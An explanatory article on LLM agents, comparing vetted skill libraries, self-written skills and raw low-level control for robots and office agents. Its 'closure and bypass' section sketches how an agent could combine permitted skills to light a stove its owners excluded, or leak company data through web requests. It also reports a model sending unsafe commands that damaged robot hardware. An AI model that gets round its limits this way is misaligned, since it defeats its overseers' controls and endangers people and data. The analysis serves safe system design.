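# Agents that write their own skills as an alternative to raw control

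## Vetted skills, raw control and the choice between them

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and surrounding software carries them out. The software determines which actions are available. A model may be able to explain how to descale a coffee machine, but it can't descale one unless its robot accepts commands that move an arm. An agent's developers can write a short list of permitted actions and check each one, or they can give the model the machine's lowest-level controls and let it work out the rest. This choice affects how much the agent gets done and how well people can predict what it might do.

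One example is a household robot told to put a moka pot on the stove. It is the running example in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical machines. Another example is d0, an office agent at the cloud-hosting company Vercel that translates employees' typed chat questions into queries on the company's database.

A *primitive* is a basic operation that the agent can call and that is not built from its other skills, such as "close the gripper" for the robot or "read a file" for the office agent. A *skill* is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse. The robot might have one that finds the pot's handle, grasps it and lifts; d0 had one that looked up how two tables of company data join. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an overview of such skills, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies,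 a policy that picks the actions, a condition for stopping, and a callable interface with a name and parameters. This definition extends the "option" of reinforcement learning. The lifting skill applies when the pot is in view, and it stops when the pot has left the surface or the grasp has failed.

A *curated library* is a set of primitives and skills that people have vetted and that the agent cannot change. *Raw control* is direct access to the lowest interface available, which means joint and gripper commands on a robot, or an unrestricted shell (a command line that can run any program) on a computer. "Lowest available" is a loose standard. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a direct-control condition for comparison in which the model sets a target for the robot's fingertips and ordinary software works out the joint angles.

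### A menu and a program

Two 2022 systems from Google's robotics group show what a restricted interface looks like. Both are now dated, but later designs still borrow from them.

SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a kitchen robot, picks one skill at a time from a fixed menu. Each skill has a short English label, such as "pick up the sponge". For every label the language model estimates how likely that skill is to be a useful next step, and a separately trained value function estimates, from what the robot currently sees, how likely the skill is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two:

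score = *p*(useful next step | instruction and steps so far) × *p*(skill succeeds | current state)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds its label to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest. When asked for help with a spilled drink, an unconstrained language model offered to call a cleaner or to vacuum, neither of which the robot could do. SayCan planned to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user, and the robot did so.

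On 101 instructions, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time in a mock kitchen and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. Each step is a phrase from the menu of skills, so a bystander can read what the robot is about to do. Ahn and colleagues called the range and capability of those skills the system's main bottleneck. When they added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the underlying movements failed when chained together.

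In Code as Policies, by Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), the model writes a short Python program using perception and movement functions that the designers supply. To move a coke can a bit to the right, a planner that chooses from a menu needs a skill for that kind of movement. The paper's example program instead grasps the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and lets go. On simulated tabletop tasks of a kind absent from the model's examples, such programs succeeded 80% of the time on multi-step jobs, against 64% for a planner that worked in plain language. They also succeeded 62% of the time on jobs that need geometry, such as laying blocks in a diagonal line, to which the plain-language planner did not apply.

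The vetting has two parts. People choose the supplied functions, and before a program runs, a check rejects it if it contains import statements, certain special variables, or calls to the Python commands that execute further code. The check restricts which functions a program can reach, but it doesn't assess the combined effect of a long series of permitted calls. Much as with SayCan, the available control primitives limit what the programs can do, and Liang and colleagues list this among the main limits.

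For vetting, the basic operations available to an agent matter more than whether it chooses them from a menu or combines them in programs. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot interfaces, varies the two separately. It tests the same agents with six kinds of command, from joint angles to whole skills such as picking and placing, and offers each kind both one action at a time and inside programs. An agent that issues joint angles one by one is choosing from a menu but has something very close to raw control, while an agent that writes elaborate programs over five vetted skills does not.

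### What curation is for, and what it costs

A curated library is useful because it is short enough for people to inspect and test. Jiang and colleagues compare a vetted skill to a tested library function in ordinary programming, which is more reliable than code written on the spot because somebody has already found its mistakes. Testing has to continue, though. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which announces testing tools for office skills, says that most people who write these skills are experts in their own field, not engineers, and that they had no good way to tell whether a skill still worked with a new model or had improved after an edit.

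Vetting skills also matters for security. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* advises reading all the files in a skill from a less trusted source before using it, paying close attention to the code it depends on and any instructions to contact outside networks. A careful person can do this for twenty skills, but it is much harder for a library that grows by forty in a day.

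A fixed set of vetted skills can leave an agent unable to do tasks that nobody listed. *ELEVATE* (Liu, Corcodel and Zhao, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm on its back that has to reach a rack high on a wall. The robot could reach it by rearing up and bracing its front feet against the wall, but its one controller covers only walking and ordinary arm movements, so no sequence of calls to that controller will get the arm high enough. In an office, the same gap tends to create maintenance work. At one point d0 had 17 specialised tools, and Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025) reports that it needed another patch for every unforeseen case and recalibrated constraints for every new model.

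Vercel responded by deleting nearly all of them. The new d0 got a shell inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that held the files describing the company's data, and kept one dedicated tool for running database queries. It answered all five test questions, while the old version had answered four, and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. The test was small, and Vercel chose the questions and sells the sandbox product that the new version runs on. One failed query of 724 seconds makes up more than half of the old version's total time, but the new version was still more than twice as fast with that query left out of both totals. *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* (Stephen, 2026) reports that after a similar change to another Vercel agent, which summarises sales calls, the cost per call fell from about $1.00 to about $0.25 and the output improved.

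OpenRUA, a robotics system described by Li and colleagues, gives an off-the-shelf coding agent little more than a terminal, the robot's standard messaging interface, some documentation and a few starter scripts. With a strong model, it reached 99.0% on CaP-Bench, a benchmark of robot manipulation. They think ready-made functions make up for ability the model lacks, so a stronger model needs fewer of them. If they are right, the performance argument for a curated library weakens with every generation of models, and a developer who keeps one for safety is at a growing disadvantage to rivals who don't.

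An easy way to avoid the choice is to keep the library and add a "run any command" entry. The library then no longer limits the agent, though it still looks curated, because the agent can use the new entry to do everything the library otherwise excludes.

### Letting the agent add to the library

Self-extension is meant as a middle way between vetted skills and raw control. The agent has a *self-extending library*, meaning that it keeps its skills and may add new ones. The additions come in three forms, which differ considerably in how well a person can check them.

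The simplest kind of skill is code. The agent writes a function that calls existing functions, names it and stores it, and a programmer can read it line by line. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is the best-known example. Code as Policies already had an early form of the idea, since a generated program could call a function that did not exist yet, and another call to the model would then write it.

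Skills can also take the form of written instructions. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025, are folders containing a text file of guidance and, if needed, scripts. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude model, starts with only each skill's name and description, and opens the full text when a task seems to call for it. One such skill explains how to fill in PDF forms and includes a script that extracts the form's fields. People write most of these skills, but Anthropic advises users to have Claude record its own successful approaches and common mistakes as skills, and hopes eventually to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Anyone can read the guidance, but its effects are harder to predict because an agent has to interpret the text before anything runs, and two readings of the same sentence can lead to different commands.

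The last form is the learned controller, and ELEVATE is the clearest example. Its agent first tries to solve a task by writing and repairing programs that use its existing controllers. When several sensible strategies run into the same physical limit, it concludes that a capability is missing. It then sets up a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a new controller learns by trial and error in simulation, and writes the rewards, the order of training and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the controller passes validation, it joins the library and the agent tries the original task again. The robot acquired controllers for rearing up against a wall, using its arm from that stance and getting down. On the five tasks beyond its original abilities, it succeeded at least 98.4% of the time, while coding agents with a fixed library completed none of them. However, Liu and colleagues supplied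 two training templates, the simulator and most of the training settings.

Unlike the other forms, a learned controller can't be usefully read, which matters for safety. It is a neural network that sends targets to 18 joints fifty times a second, and people can only test what it does. Because it controls the joints directly instead of combining older skills, an agent that can train one has something close to raw control, at least in simulation.

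It also matters when an agent writes its skills. In Ge and colleagues' system, a programming agent writes and revises robot tools during development, with some human guidance, and the validated versions are then frozen. During evaluation, a second agent can choose among these tools and set their parameters, but it cannot alter them. Voyager, by contrast, adds skills as it works and can reuse them in later tasks. ELEVATE does the same over its series of simulated tasks, although the controllers it transferred to a physical robot got no further training there.

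Freezing a skill library gives people a chance to review what the agent wrote. If they reject the skills they don't like, the result is a curated library written by an agent. When the library grows during use, the only check on a new skill before its next call is usually an *acceptance test*, which the skill must pass before it is stored. In Voyager, another language model did the checking. Freezing also has a drawback, since code fixed in advance can't be revised when it fails. Li and colleagues report on a system called VLCP that rewrites its control program in the middle of an attempt. Over 57 simulated tasks, it succeeded 35.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% when it could write the program only once, at the start. This suggests that code fixed in advance can miss a lot, but the figures don't carry over directly to skill libraries, because VLCP made many more calls to the model when rewriting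 and was repairing a program for its current task rather than building a library.

### Closure and bypass

The *closure* of a set of primitives is everything an agent can achieve by combining them in a given language. It depends on the language because an agent that writes Python can specify "ten centimetres to the left", while one limited to a menu of fixed phrases cannot, even if both drive the same arm. A *bypass* is an effect that the curated library was meant to rule out but that the agent produces anyway, either by avoiding the vetted skills or by combining them.

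An agent can combine vetted skills to do something its library was meant to prevent. Suppose a family leaves "turn on the stove" out of its robot's library because they want a person to do that, but includes a skill for pushing objects sideways to clear the worktop. Told to make coffee, the robot could use only vetted commands to write a new skill that pushes the edge of the stove's knob until the burner lights. Similarly, an office agent with no tool for sending data outside the company, but with tools for reading files and fetching web pages, could send out sales figures by requesting a web address that contains them. Either agent could do this without bad intentions, just by persisting with its task. An agent with a fixed library could also stumble on the same steps, but one that writes skills can save them under a name and reuse them.

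The first question is whether an agent that extends its own skill library can get as much done as one with raw control, at a similar cost. The second is whether being able to write skills lets the agent bypass the limits that vetting was supposed to set.

Supporters of self-extension hold that a growing library can close most of the gap with raw control while still producing named skills that others can inspect and test. Supporters of raw control argue that strong models do best with the fewest layers between them and the system they control, and that any library, whoever writes it, will lag behind what the model could have done directly. Critics of self-extension reply that an agent that writes its own skills gets raw control anyway, only more slowly, so vetting the original skills no longer does much to limit it. Others would place the safety limits beneath the library instead, in an *enforcement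 layer* that the agent cannot edit and that every command must pass through to reach the motors or the operating system.

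## The case for letting the agent extend its own library

People who write a fixed library must guess which skills the agent will need. They put work into each skill before they know whether it will be useful, and skills go out of date as tasks and software change. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, lists these among the reasons fixed libraries fail. Supporters of self-extension want the agent to write skills when its work requires them and keep the ones that succeed.

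Some supporters see this as a new kind of training. For Jim Fan, an NVIDIA researcher who advised the Voyager project, "training" now means running code, and the "trained model" is the collection of skills the agent has built up, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The underlying language model does not change.

### How Voyager writes and keeps a skill

Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in *VOYAGER* (2023), plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools for reaching rarer materials. The game sets no final goal, so Voyager asks GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, for a new task that isn't too hard. The prompt describes the character's belongings, surroundings and health, and lists the tasks it has completed or failed. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum. The prompt rules out tasks such as building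 or placing things, because Voyager can't see the screen to confirm that they worked.

GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function can call Voyager's primitives, which include eight functions that Wang and colleagues wrote for jobs such as mining, crafting, smelting and fighting, and others from Mineflayer, a programming interface for controlling Minecraft characters. These primitives handle many of the steps in a task. One call to the mining function, for example, finds blocks of the right kind, walks to them, digs them out and collects them.

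Voyager runs the program and collects three kinds of feedback:

- Messages from the game report what is missing, for example that making a stick takes two more planks.
- The code interpreter reports errors. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the error led it to craft a wooden axe instead.
- A separate GPT-4 prompt acts as a critic. It reads the task and the character's state, decides whether the task succeeded and, if it failed, suggests what to change.

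All of this goes into the next attempt. After four failures Voyager moves on to another task, though it may come back later.

If the critic approves, Voyager adds the function to the library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, describes it in a few sentences, and Voyager converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 suggests in general terms how to solve it. Voyager finds the five skills whose descriptions best match the suggestion and the latest feedback from the game and adds their code to GPT-4's prompt. In a test of 309 retrievals, the five included the relevant skill 96.5% of the time.

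The skills that Wang and colleagues print include one that smelts five pieces of raw iron. The curriculum gives such tasks in the form "Smelt [quantity] [item]". The program checks whether the character has a furnace and, if it doesn't, calls `craftFurnace`, which isn't among the supplied primitives, so Voyager must have written it earlier. The program then places the furnace in an empty spot beside the character and smelts the iron with coal. For smelting tasks the critic only has to check the final inventory, so five iron ingots are enough to pass. Once the skill is in the library, Voyager can retrieve it for a later task and call it in one line, for example when making an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds.

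This skill is less reusable than it could be. GPT-4's instructions allow each function only one input, the character itself, so the program always smelts five pieces. If a task needs twelve, GPT-4 has to call the skill repeatedly or write a new one based on the old code. Other skills in the paper have equally specific names, such as `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`.

### What the Minecraft experiments found

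Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting rounds, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier method. It reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than that method, stone tools 8.5 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. These results date from 2023 and used a model long out of date, but they made the self-extending library a standard design.

The library accounts for little of Voyager's 15.3-fold speedup over AutoGPT, the best of the comparison agents. AutoGPT took 92 rounds on average to get a wooden tool, Voyager took 6, and Voyager without its library took 7. The curriculum and the critic mattered far more to exploration. The number of items Voyager found fell by 93% when Wang and colleagues put tasks in random order and by 73% when they removed the critic.

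The library helped later in the game. Without it, Voyager needed 29 rounds to reach iron tools instead of 21, and its discoveries levelled off towards the end of a run. Only the full version made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. This is roughly what we would expect if skills build on each other, since an agent with a nearly empty library has little to reuse. However, three runs per version is a small sample.

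Wang and colleagues also moved the finished library to a new Minecraft world, emptied the character's inventory and set four tasks that Voyager had not seen. They gave the same library to AutoGPT, which normally has no skill library. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 rounds.

| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
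| Diamond pickaxe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (39) | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (26) | 3 of 3 (18) |

With Voyager's skill library, AutoGPT went from no successes to four out of twelve, so the skills were of some use to an agent that had not written them. Voyager succeeded eleven times out of twelve even without the library, so for Voyager the library mostly saved time, cutting the number of rounds by a fifth to a half.

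None of this tests a self-extending library against raw control. Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion, language-model agents designed for text tasks, which they adapted to write code for the same game interface. They left out agents that take the screen as input and control the keyboard and mouse, because they thought Voyager's high-level interface would make the comparison unfair. They also didn't compare Voyager with an agent using a skill library written by people.

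Minecraft is also a forgiving place to learn by trial and error. When the character dies, it comes back near the same spot with all its belongings. A robot that drops a moka pot of boiling coffee has no such protection, and Wang and colleagues write that people would need to add safety constraints before using Voyager's approach on physical robots.

### Why skills might compound

The main argument for self-extension is that an agent can build complex skills out of simpler ones, which, Wang and colleagues write, "compounds VOYAGER's capabilities rapidly over time". This could work because stored skills leave the model fewer steps to get wrong. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right about 35% of the time. If a stored skill that always works covers seven of the steps, the model has only three left to write, and its chance of success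 rises to about 73%.

This argument depends on the stored skill being reliable. By the same arithmetic, if the skill works only half the time, the chance of success falls back to about 36%, and the library adds almost nothing. Mistakes can also compound, because a faulty skill may become part of many later ones. Jiang and colleagues call this recursive error amplification and want a quality check each time the agent generates a skill. They think Voyager did well partly because a game gives clear signals of success. They warn that where such signals are missing, self-written skills can make an agent worse, as happened on average in the SkillsBench tests.

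Supporters also value code because people can read and repair it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a code skill gives the same output for the same input, which allows ordinary software testing. Another skill from Voyager's library, `craftWoodenPlanks`, has a bug that a programmer can quickly find by reading the code. The program checks whether the character is carrying a log and, if not, calls a skill that mines one. It then uses the first check's empty result to choose which planks to craft, so crafting fails. Repeating the check after mining fixes the bug. A comparable mistake in a neural network's weights couldn't be found or fixed this way.

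The example also shows the limits of readability. The faulty skill got into the library, presumably because the character already had a log when Voyager tested it. Readable code is safer only if someone reads it, and Voyager's design has no step where a person reviews the code.

Adding skills leaves the model's weights unchanged, so developers can improve an agent even when they can reach its model only through a paid service, as was the case with GPT-4. They also avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities while training on new ones. Wang (2026) writes in the O'Reilly article *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, "An agent can get better at its job without a new model." Deleting a bad skill is also much easier than removing a bad habit from a trained model, but it can break other skills. The iron-smelting skill, for example, calls `craftFurnace` and would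 fail without it.

Finally, a self-extending agent can fill gaps that its designers didn't foresee. Voyager's curriculum adapts to the agent's surroundings, so an agent that starts in a desert can learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. A household robot with no skill for unscrewing a moka pot could write one the first time somebody asks for coffee, as long as it can grip things and turn its wrist. As with Code as Policies, the agent can still only write skills that its primitives make possible.

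### Rebuilding abstractions from below

Voyager's designers gave it convenient primitives. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the robot benchmark CaP-Bench, proposes the more ambitious approach of starting the agent with low-level primitives and letting it work out the convenient functions for itself. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on Voyager.

Fu and colleagues found that models control robots more successfully when people supply high-level functions, but they think these functions also limit what programs can do. A program with low-level operations can try one way of locating an object and fall back on another if the first fails, which isn't possible with only a ready-made "find the object" function. Fu and colleagues want a "scalable middle ground" in which agents "recover structure from low-level primitives themselves".

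To build such a library, they collected the successful programs that twelve models had written for seven simulated tasks and extracted the functions defined in them. They then asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to pick out logic that recurred and wasn't tied to a single task. This produced nine functions, which their own agent could call instead of writing the same fiddly code each time. The agent could still use its low-level operations. With this library and several other aids, it matched or beat human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

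The best performance argument for self-extension may be that it avoids two problems. A fixed library can hold an agent back, and raw control makes it solve the same small problems repeatedly. An agent that builds its own library on top of low-level operations might avoid both. However, Fu and colleagues' middle ground is between human-written abstractions and none, and the agent can use the low-level operations throughout, so the proposal does very little to limit the agent.

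### From research to products

Google now offers developers a version of this idea in its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. Nigam and Saboo (2026) describe it as a "skill factory" in *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*. The kit's skills, like Anthropic's, are mostly written instructions. An agent with ten skills installed starts with about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of names and descriptions instead of about 10,000 tokens of full instructions.

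The factory is a skill whose instructions explain how to write other skills. It includes the format's specification and a finished example. In the guide's demonstration, a user asks for a skill that reviews Python code for security vulnerabilities. The agent reads the specification and the example, then writes a new file with steps for checking things like passwords and encryption, and a format for reporting each problem's severity. More than 40 other products use the same format, so the file works in them too.

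Nigam and Saboo write that such an agent can expand its abilities "without human intervention", but they recommend that a person review each new skill and that developers test it before deployment. The example is closer to this cautious approach, since it has the agent output a file for the user to save. Its other rules mostly concern format, such as the length of the name and description, and none of them checks whether the security advice is good.

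Voyager stores a program after it has worked in the game, whereas the agent in Google's factory writes the security checklist from the model's existing knowledge, before anyone has tried it. Such a checklist can make reviews more consistent, but it contains no lessons from experience, and the guide reports no measurements of whether agents do better with the skills they write.

OpenClaw, an agent framework that Jiang and colleagues discuss, takes self-extension further. It gives an agent four basic tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands, and encourages it to write its own extensions instead of downloading them. The skills the agent writes run with full access to the computer. OpenClaw's popularity shows that people want agents that extend themselves, but its agents have raw control from the start.

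### What newer systems store and revise

Research on changing libraries has grown quickly. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. In these papers, "skill" has six meanings. It can refer to code like Voyager's, short written lessons, folders of instructions and scripts, or trained additions to a model's weights. Li treats the other two meanings, records of past attempts and labels for what an agent can do, as borderline cases.

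Newer systems also do more with their skills after storing them. Voyager mainly adds skills, so its library keeps growing. The survey does not count growth alone as learning, and a larger library makes it harder to find the right skill. In Single-Agent-Skills, the clearest controlled test that Li found, performance dropped sharply once the library had more than roughly 64 to 128 skills.

Many systems therefore revise their libraries as they go. AutoRefine merges duplicate skills and removes those that are rarely useful. SkillOpt edits a skill's written instructions and keeps a change only if results improve on tasks set aside for testing. PSN reorganises how skills call one another, and undoes the change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. To undo a change, a system has to record which version of a skill replaced which, and ideally why. That record would also help a person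 trace how a harmful skill got into the library.

Some newer systems give up readability, one of the advantages that Voyager's supporters claimed. MetaClaw keeps written skills for quick changes but periodically trains the most common ones into additional model weights. A trained skill can take less compute to use, since the agent no longer has to read the instructions each time, but it is as unreadable as ELEVATE's controllers.

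## The case for raw control

Supporters of raw control think a skill library limits a capable agent, even when the agent writes the skills itself, because those skills can do only what the supplied primitives allow. They would rather give the agent the machine's own interface and let it write whatever each task needs.

### A coding agent at a robot's terminal

Their best evidence is OpenRUA, the robotics system that reached 99.0% on CaP-Bench. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) put Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, at a terminal on a simulated robot's computer, where it could use ROS 2, the standard software that research robots use to publish sensor readings and accept motion commands. The prompt gave the task and told the agent to identify the robot, finish the job and check the result. The agent had no robot demonstrations to learn from, and every attempt began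 with a fresh folder, so nothing carried over from earlier ones.

One CaP-Bench task is to fit a nut with a handle over a peg. In one attempt, the agent saved an overhead picture with depth measurements and wrote a program to turn them into positions. It enlarged the part of the picture that showed the nut and drew a grid over it to judge the handle's angle. After closing the gripper, it checked that it was holding the nut by comparing the gap between the fingers, 30.35 mm, with its earlier estimate of the handle's width, 30.4 mm.

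With Claude Opus 5, OpenRUA succeeded in 99.0% of 700 attempts at seven tasks. Programs that experts wrote for each task averaged 82.6%, and the best earlier agent averaged 81.0%. OpenRUA also reached 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar tabletop tasks by moving the objects or altering the goal. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365, it scored 39.4% overall, compared with 57.1% for the best version of Harness VLA, an agent that can hand movements to a trained neural network. OpenRUA beat Harness VLA only on multi-step tasks of types missing from that network's training, where it scored 28.1% and Harness VLA scored at most 15.0%.

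Chu and colleagues took the results for competing systems from published papers, and most of those systems ran on older models. They write that the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the interface. The simulation also paused whenever the agent was thinking, while events in a real kitchen would continue.

### What supplied functions leave out

The best earlier agent on CaP-Bench was ASPIRE, which debugs robot programs and stores the fixes that work in a growing skill library. In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a fixed set of functions for perception, planning and control makes debugging tractable and safe but limits what the agent can express. If a task needs a sensor or a kind of movement outside that set, the agent has to approximate it inefficiently or wait for people to extend the set.

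Chu and colleagues see this in the nut task. Three agents that had built up skills or programs beforehand succeeded 0%, 1% and 9% of the time, while OpenRUA succeeded every time. CaP-Bench documents no function for reading force on its simulated robots, so the other three agents could not store a skill that used force readings to fit the nut onto the peg. OpenRUA's agent found the force sensor through ROS 2 and wrote a program that inserted the nut in seven short movements, with a force reading after each.

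Later results weaken this example. ASPIRE scored 9% on nut assembly with Claude Opus 4.6, but Li and colleagues report that with the same robot functions it scored 98% with Opus 5, the model OpenRUA used, and 100% with Opus 5.5. So most of the gap on this task seems to have come from the model, and much less from the missing force readings than it first appeared.

Missing sensors can still matter a lot. Li and colleagues also describe FORCA, a study that kept the model, skills and instructions the same and varied only whether programs could use force data. The robot turned a door handle in ten of ten trials with force data and in one without it. So the limit Lu and colleagues describe is real, but a strong model can work around more of it than the first results suggested.

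### Computation and built-in knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, makes the general argument against built-in structure. Sutton writes that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes that system. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar histories. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

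A library of robot skills written by people is built-in knowledge of this sort, so Sutton's argument suggests it would help today's agents and hinder later ones. OpenRUA's results fit his claim that more computation improves performance, at least for a while. On LIBERO-PRO's multi-step tasks, Opus 5 solved 50% of attempts within 100 turns and 70% within 200, without anyone adding new tools. It gained little after that, finishing at 72.5%.

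The lesson counts less clearly against a library that the agent writes. Sutton wants agents that can "discover like we can" instead of containing what people have discovered, and an agent that works out its own grasping routine is doing roughly that. His argument still applies to the parts of a self-extending library that people design, such as its primitives and its rules for storing and retrieving skills. It also applies to raw control in OpenRUA, which has less built-in structure than a skill library but still relies on decades of human engineering inside ROS 2, including software that converts a position in space into joint angles.

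### Libraries as a substitute for ability

If a skill library mainly makes up for what a model can't do, weak models should lose the most without one. OpenRUA's results on LIBERO-PRO's multi-step tasks are consistent with this. When Chu and colleagues replaced Opus 5 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, success fell from 72.5% to 24.0%, with 200 attempts per model. Sonnet 5 costs less per token, but each success cost $93.30, compared with $18.90 for Opus 5, because Sonnet 5 took far more turns and usually failed. They didn't test whether a library would have improved Sonnet 5's results.

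In *Embodied Skill Bench*, Han and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without a skill library on 100 altered LIBERO-PRO tasks. They assembled 250 skills, including trained neural networks for actions such as picking and placing, tools for locating objects, and written advice on planning and recovery. Some agents could act only through a selection of these skills, while others had no skills and moved the gripper through basic commands.

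| Model | Basic commands only | Skills only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 11% | 63% |
| Kimi-K3 | 43% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% |

With skills, all four models performed at nearly the same level. The skill library raised the weaker models to about 60% but, in a separate run, lowered the strongest one to about the same level. Skills did save a lot of time, with GPT-6 Astra taking 3.4 minutes per task with them and 20.5 without.

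One task shows how skills can limit a strong model. The robot had to pick up the bowl next to a small dish and put it on a plate, but a similar bowl stood nearby. GPT-6 Astra called the pick-and-place skill, which moved the wrong bowl. The model recognised the mistake and described the right bowl in more and more detail, but after six calls that bowl was still beside the dish. When it used basic commands instead, the model picked up the right bowl and, after some corrections, completed the task.

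These results fit the suggestion by Li and colleagues that ready-made functions make up for missing ability. Several features of the experiment limit how far it can settle the matter:

- The agents without skills had no shell and could not write programs, so they did not have raw control in OpenRUA's sense. Opus 5 managed 44% this way and 87.0% in OpenRUA. The two studies used different selections of LIBERO-PRO tasks, but the size of the gap suggests that being able to write code matters a great deal.
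- The 61% depends on which skills the agent gets. GPT-5.6-Sol made the selection for each task, and in further tests with that model, changing the selection moved success anywhere from 36% to 77%. A better set might have cost GPT-6 Astra much less.
- Each model attempted each task once per condition, with one set of starting positions.
- No agent added to its library from experience. The experiment shows that a fixed library can hold back a strong model, but a growing one might have gained a skill for telling the two bowls apart.

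### Moving the gripper without any skills

Direct control has also been compared with *end-to-end policies*, learned models that map camera images and other observations to low-level actions without a library in between. In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera views and specified a target position, angle and opening for either gripper. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements. Zhang and colleagues left out functions for picking and placing because those would have solved part of each task for the model.

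GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.34%. Direct control barely worked for GPT-5.5, a model one generation older, which succeeded in only 0.88% of attempts with the same interface. Unlike the trained policies, the language models also received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark scores it.

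Behind the overall ranking, results differed widely by type of task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 31% of open-ended tasks, where the robot has to interpret an instruction or an image, compared with 2% for the best-ranked trained policy. On tasks that need precision, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with nearly 17% for that policy. It also did poorly when objects were moving or both arms had to work together. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which one trained policy did 59% of the time. In a stacking task, it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

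Such weaknesses are a reason to keep trained skills available. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 50 paired runs on RoboDojo tasks in which the model either controlled the grippers directly or supervised a policy trained on those tasks. Scores included credit for partial completion. The model averaged 37.81 with direct control and 62.60 when supervising the policy, which supplied about 86% of the movements.

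Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. Other robots have since done much better. Li and colleagues report that AMP1, in which a model controls an arm by writing Python and has no ready-made skills for grasping or placing, succeeded in 104 of 108 physical trials with Claude Opus 5.5. But a robot with a high success rate can still occasionally move dangerously. Some of OpenRUA's failures in simulation involved motions that would have hit the table, and Chu and colleagues want independently enforced limits on its commands before anyone uses it on a real robot.

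### Competition and upkeep

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that developers may abandon restricted agents even if they would prefer to keep them. The essay compares "agent AIs", which act for themselves, with "tool AIs", which only give answers and leave people to decide whether to act on them. Tool AIs are more restricted than agents with a skill library. Keeping people involved slows a system down. If human checks take up half the time in a trading system, making everything else instantaneous can only double its speed. As the machine improves, waiting for people holds it back more, and users who remove them get ahead. A self-extending skill library would have the same bottleneck if a person had to review every new skill.

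Gwern also argues that agents will be at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always choose to behave like a tool. By the same reasoning, an agent with raw control and a copy of the library can do anything an agent restricted to the library can, and more. Gwern's argument assumes that the agent can learn when its extra options don't help, which may not hold in practice. Han and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its basic commands, a shell and the skills, and let it use, change or ignore the skills. It succeeded on 85% of tasks, compared with 92% when it had only the basic commands. On the bowl task, it made two failed calls to a trained policy before taking over. The difference of seven tasks comes from one run and could be chance. There is no sign that the extra options raised the agent's success rate, but they did cut its time by 12%.

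The comparison with tool AI exaggerates the pressure, because an agent with a good library can already act without waiting for anyone. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of freer systems. The argument is a prediction about what people will choose under competition, and it gives no reason to think their choice will be safe.

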